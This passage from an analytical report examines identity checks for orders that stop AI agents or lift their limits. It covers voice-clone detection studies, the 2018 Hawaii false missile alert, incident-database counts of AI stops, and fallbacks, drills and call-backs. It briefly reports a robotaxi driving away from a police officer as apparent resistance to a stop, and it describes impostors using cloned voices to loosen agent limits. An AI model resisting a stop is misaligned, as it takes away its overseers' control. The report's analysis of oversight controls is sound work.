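For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same speaker, they judged the voices to be from different people 41 per cent of the time. They made the same judgement about two real recordings of one speaker 31 per cent of the time. In another experiment, reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, participants labelled clones as human 70 per cent of the time and real voices 72 per cent of the time.

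The table converts these results into error rates for an operator who refuses every caller whose voice seems wrong.

| Experiment and question | Clones refused (s) | Genuine voices refused (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, same person? (median listener) | 17% | 0% |
| Tang and Groh, same person? | 41% | 31% |
| Barrington and colleagues, real or artificial? | 61% | 33% |
| *Voice clones sound realistic*, human or artificial? | 30% | 28% |

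A check separates impostors from genuine callers only to the extent that s exceeds r, and in two of the four rows the gap is 10 points or less. The formula can show a large net saving even when this gap is small. With Tang and Groh's rates, judging voices by ear would prevent $1.64 million of harm from orders to lift the limit and cause $62,000 of harm. That saving comes mostly from refusing many callers, not from listening to them, since tossing a coin would save more, preventing $2 million of harm and causing $100,000.

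The two experiments on recognizing the same person's voice had very different results, perhaps because of their recordings. Barrington and colleagues used clips that each speaker had recorded through one web application, while Tang and Groh used separate interviews and podcasts, in which a person's voice varies more. A person's voice would probably vary even more in a phone call from an evacuation, which would raise r.

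Few of these listeners knew the speaker well, whereas the night operator may hear the director every day. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 78 per cent of the judgements came from listeners who could not name the speaker. Earlier research they cite found that familiarity makes people less likely to mistake one speaker for two, so familiarity should lower r, but it may not raise s. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which participants who heard a clone of a professor they knew identified it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. Of the twelve studies in the review, three found accuracy between 50 and 60 per cent and five found accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent, though several of those five used older cloning methods.

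Distraction may matter less than expected. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to tell real newsreaders from clones, sometimes while doing a simple memory task. The memory task did not generally reduce their accuracy, and they did better while watching related news footage. But a laboratory memory task is a poor substitute for a night-time alarm, when the operator's job may depend on answering correctly.

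Listening to a scam call is a little closer to that situation. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 participants 16 short clips of fraudulent calls about banking, tax, lotteries and prizes. Half the clips were artificial. Participants classified only 37.5 per cent correctly, worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the artificial voices reproduced. The sample was small, and the voices were generic, not clones of people the participants knew. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that participants did better than chance with both faces and voices. For an override, however, "better than chance" is far short of the 95 per cent assumed in the formula's example.

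There is also little sign that the operator could quickly learn to recognize artificial speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but didn't make them better at identifying it. An earlier study in the review by Gohsen and colleagues found that training helped. Since cloning methods keep improving, though, a company would do better to train staff not to rely on the voice.

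### An authenticated officer and a false alarm

Accurate identity checks would not have stopped the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, because the person who sent it was allowed to use the system. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports what investigators at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had found by the end of that month.

The night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran an unannounced missile drill as the day shift took over. At 8:05 the supervisor called the incoming officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but it contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real alert. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift was taking part and was not there to supervise.

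Three officers heard the call. The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believing the threat was real. At 8:07 that officer chose the live alert from a menu that also listed test messages. The software showed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, and the officer clicked "yes". Phones across the state then received a warning of an incoming missile.

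It took 38 minutes to correct the alert through the same channels:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission, which does not send an all-clear |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the correction |
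| 8:30 | Staff reach the federal emergency agency on the second attempt, and agree within a minute on the type of message to send |
| 8:45 | Phones, televisions and radios receive the correction |

The agency had never planned for a false alert, so staff had to choose a message type and write the correction while calls from the public jammed their phone lines. The governor knew by 8:09 that there was no missile but did not say so on Twitter until 8:24, and he later said this was because he did not know his password. This was a false refusal of an official who could have helped to correct the mistake, after the system had immediately accepted the officer who made it.

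Wiley concluded that the most important missing safeguard was a procedure to prevent one person from sending the alert by mistake. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only the officer at the terminal thought the threat was real. The agency adopted a two-person rule for both tests and real launches, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

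The second officer would have contributed judgement rather than proof of identity. All three officers were properly employed and in the same room, and the other two had heard the recording correctly. The second approver of an AI override needs to exercise the same independent judgement.

An identity check on the incoming call might also have worked, because the supervisor was impersonating Pacific Command. If the officer had called the command back, its staff would have known there was no missile. But a real missile from North Korea would reach Hawaii in roughly 20 minutes, so each minute spent on the call would leave people less time to take shelter. A false alarm would frighten the whole state, but a late alert could kill many people. Officials had therefore made the alert very easy to send, though they had much less excuse for making a false one hard to correct.

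### What the AI incident data leave out

Perez's study of AI incidents, which found no stop in about 80 per cent of them, is a possible source of evidence about AI systems themselves. Perez drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. Of its 1,480 incidents, Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance, decided the harder cases personally, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

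| What happened in the remaining 1,213 incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| A company withdrew its own system | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off worked in real time | 32 |
| No stop, although someone could have stopped the system | 340 |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
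| No stop, because the technology did not exist | 126 |

Built-in cut-offs were the least common kind among the 241 stops. Stops were more common with agents (32 per cent) than with systems that only return an answer (18 per cent), though the degree of autonomy was hard for the models to classify.

The count of stops is low partly because of how Perez defines a stop. A security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the case as having no stop because the harm was already complete. In 80 per cent of cases, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed much less often on whether a stop had been possible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. No agreement figure exists for whether authority or technology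 was missing, so the split between 506 and 126 is a rough estimate.

None of these categories records whether someone tried to stop a system and failed an identity check. "No legal authority" means that no law or rule allowed anyone to compel the stop, so it doesn't cover a manager who has the authority but can't prove who they are. Failed checks would most likely be among the 340 cases in which a stop was available but went unused. Those cases could also include people who noticed nothing, people who noticed and decided to carry on, and people who gave an order that nobody obeyed, so an identity check might have been the obstacle in many of them or in none.

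Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. In one, from 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a San Francisco police officer who had pulled it over. The coding does not show whether the car could recognise that the officer was entitled to stop it, so the apparent resistance could also have been a failure of recognition.

The database also leaves out most of the data needed to calculate the formula's left side. When a check turns away an impostor, nothing goes wrong and nobody reports an incident. A quick, successful stop may prevent the harm that would have made the news. Companies could measure r and s using override records like the one proposed for the purchasing firm, but the records would have to include refused orders as well as those staff carried out.

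### Drills, fallbacks and call-backs

A company can change r and s by adding a second identity check, but the effect depends on whether the invoker must pass both checks or only one. If one is enough, a genuine invoker is refused only when both checks reject them, so the two values of r multiply. The two values of s also multiply, because an impostor gets two chances. If both are required, an impostor must beat both checks, but a genuine invoker can be refused by either.

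The table applies this to the company in the earlier example, assuming the checks fail independently. The last two columns show the harm prevented minus the harm caused.

| Arrangement | r | s | Stopping the agents | Lifting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.10 | 0.95 | −$462,000 | +$3.78 million |
| Either of two such checks | 0.01 | 0.90 | −$13,900 | +$3.61 million |
| Both checks | 0.19 | 0.998 | −$910,100 | +$3.95 million |
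| One check, or a voice judged by ear | 0.03 | 0.39 | −$139,420 | +$1.55 million |

For the stop, a fallback removes nearly all the loss, although having no check would still be slightly better. For lifting the limit, the company does best by requiring both checks, because an alternative route saves $18,000 in lockouts but lets through $190,000 more harm from impostors. The last row uses Tang and Groh's rates to show how a careless help desk weakens a good check. The help desk reduces lockouts to almost a third, but costs the company more than $2 million in extra fraud.

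Fallback credentials therefore belong mainly on controls that restrict the system. If a company needs one for an order that loosens restrictions, it should be as strong as the original, such as a second hardware key in a safe, and the help desk should not be able to issue a new key based on a phone call alone. The fallback also has to work during the failure that disabled the first check. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own security products, and before its outages, its emergency access covered few people and few tools. By May 2026, it had built backup ways to authorize staff on 18 key services, but it has not published figures on how much faster its engineers can now get in.

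Drills lower r by giving people practice with the key, the PIN and the backup route. Cloudflare held one on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 staff. Drills can also measure r, but a few drills give only a rough estimate. If a check refuses one genuine invoker in ten, a company still has a 12 per cent chance of running 20 drills without a refusal. To be 95 per cent confident that r was below the 0.8 per cent needed to justify checking stops in the example, the company would need nearly 400 drills in a row without a refusal, so it is easier to make the stop safe enough that nobody needs to check it.

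Measuring s requires forged practice orders, like those suggested for California's testers, and Hawaii shows how such drills can go wrong. Its agency used the same screen and login for tests and live alerts, and surprised its staff with a script containing the claim that it was not a drill. Other emergency agencies told the FCC that they usually schedule drills in advance, and many alert programs keep the test system behind a separate login. A company could practise with loosening orders on a copy of the console that is not connected to the real agents. It still has to test the real stop control occasionally, and could do so at a quiet hour by pausing one agent and restarting it.

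Call-backs raise s because they do not depend on how the caller looks or sounds. At Arup, a call to the chief financial officer's listed number before the first transfer would probably have exposed the fraud. A call-back fails if the impostor has changed the listed number, for instance by persuading the same help desk that the director has a new phone. The firm should keep using the old number for several days after any change, and call it to tell the director about the change.

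Call-backs also raise r whenever a genuine invoker can't answer, which is more likely in an emergency. An unanswered call does little harm if the operator has already paused the agents, but a genuine order to lift a limit has to wait until the operator reaches the director or a named deputy.
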